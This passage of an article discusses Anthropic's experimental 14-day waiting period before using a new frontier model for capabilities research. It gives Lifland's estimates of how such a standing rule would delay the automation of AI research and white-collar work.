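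Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait two weeks before using the model for research on making AI more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work once it has cleared the model for internal use. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A modest standing rule might therefore achieve more than the six-week delay, presumably because it would apply to one model after another. But Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, which leaves Anthropic free to end it, and the company also decides which research counts as safety work.
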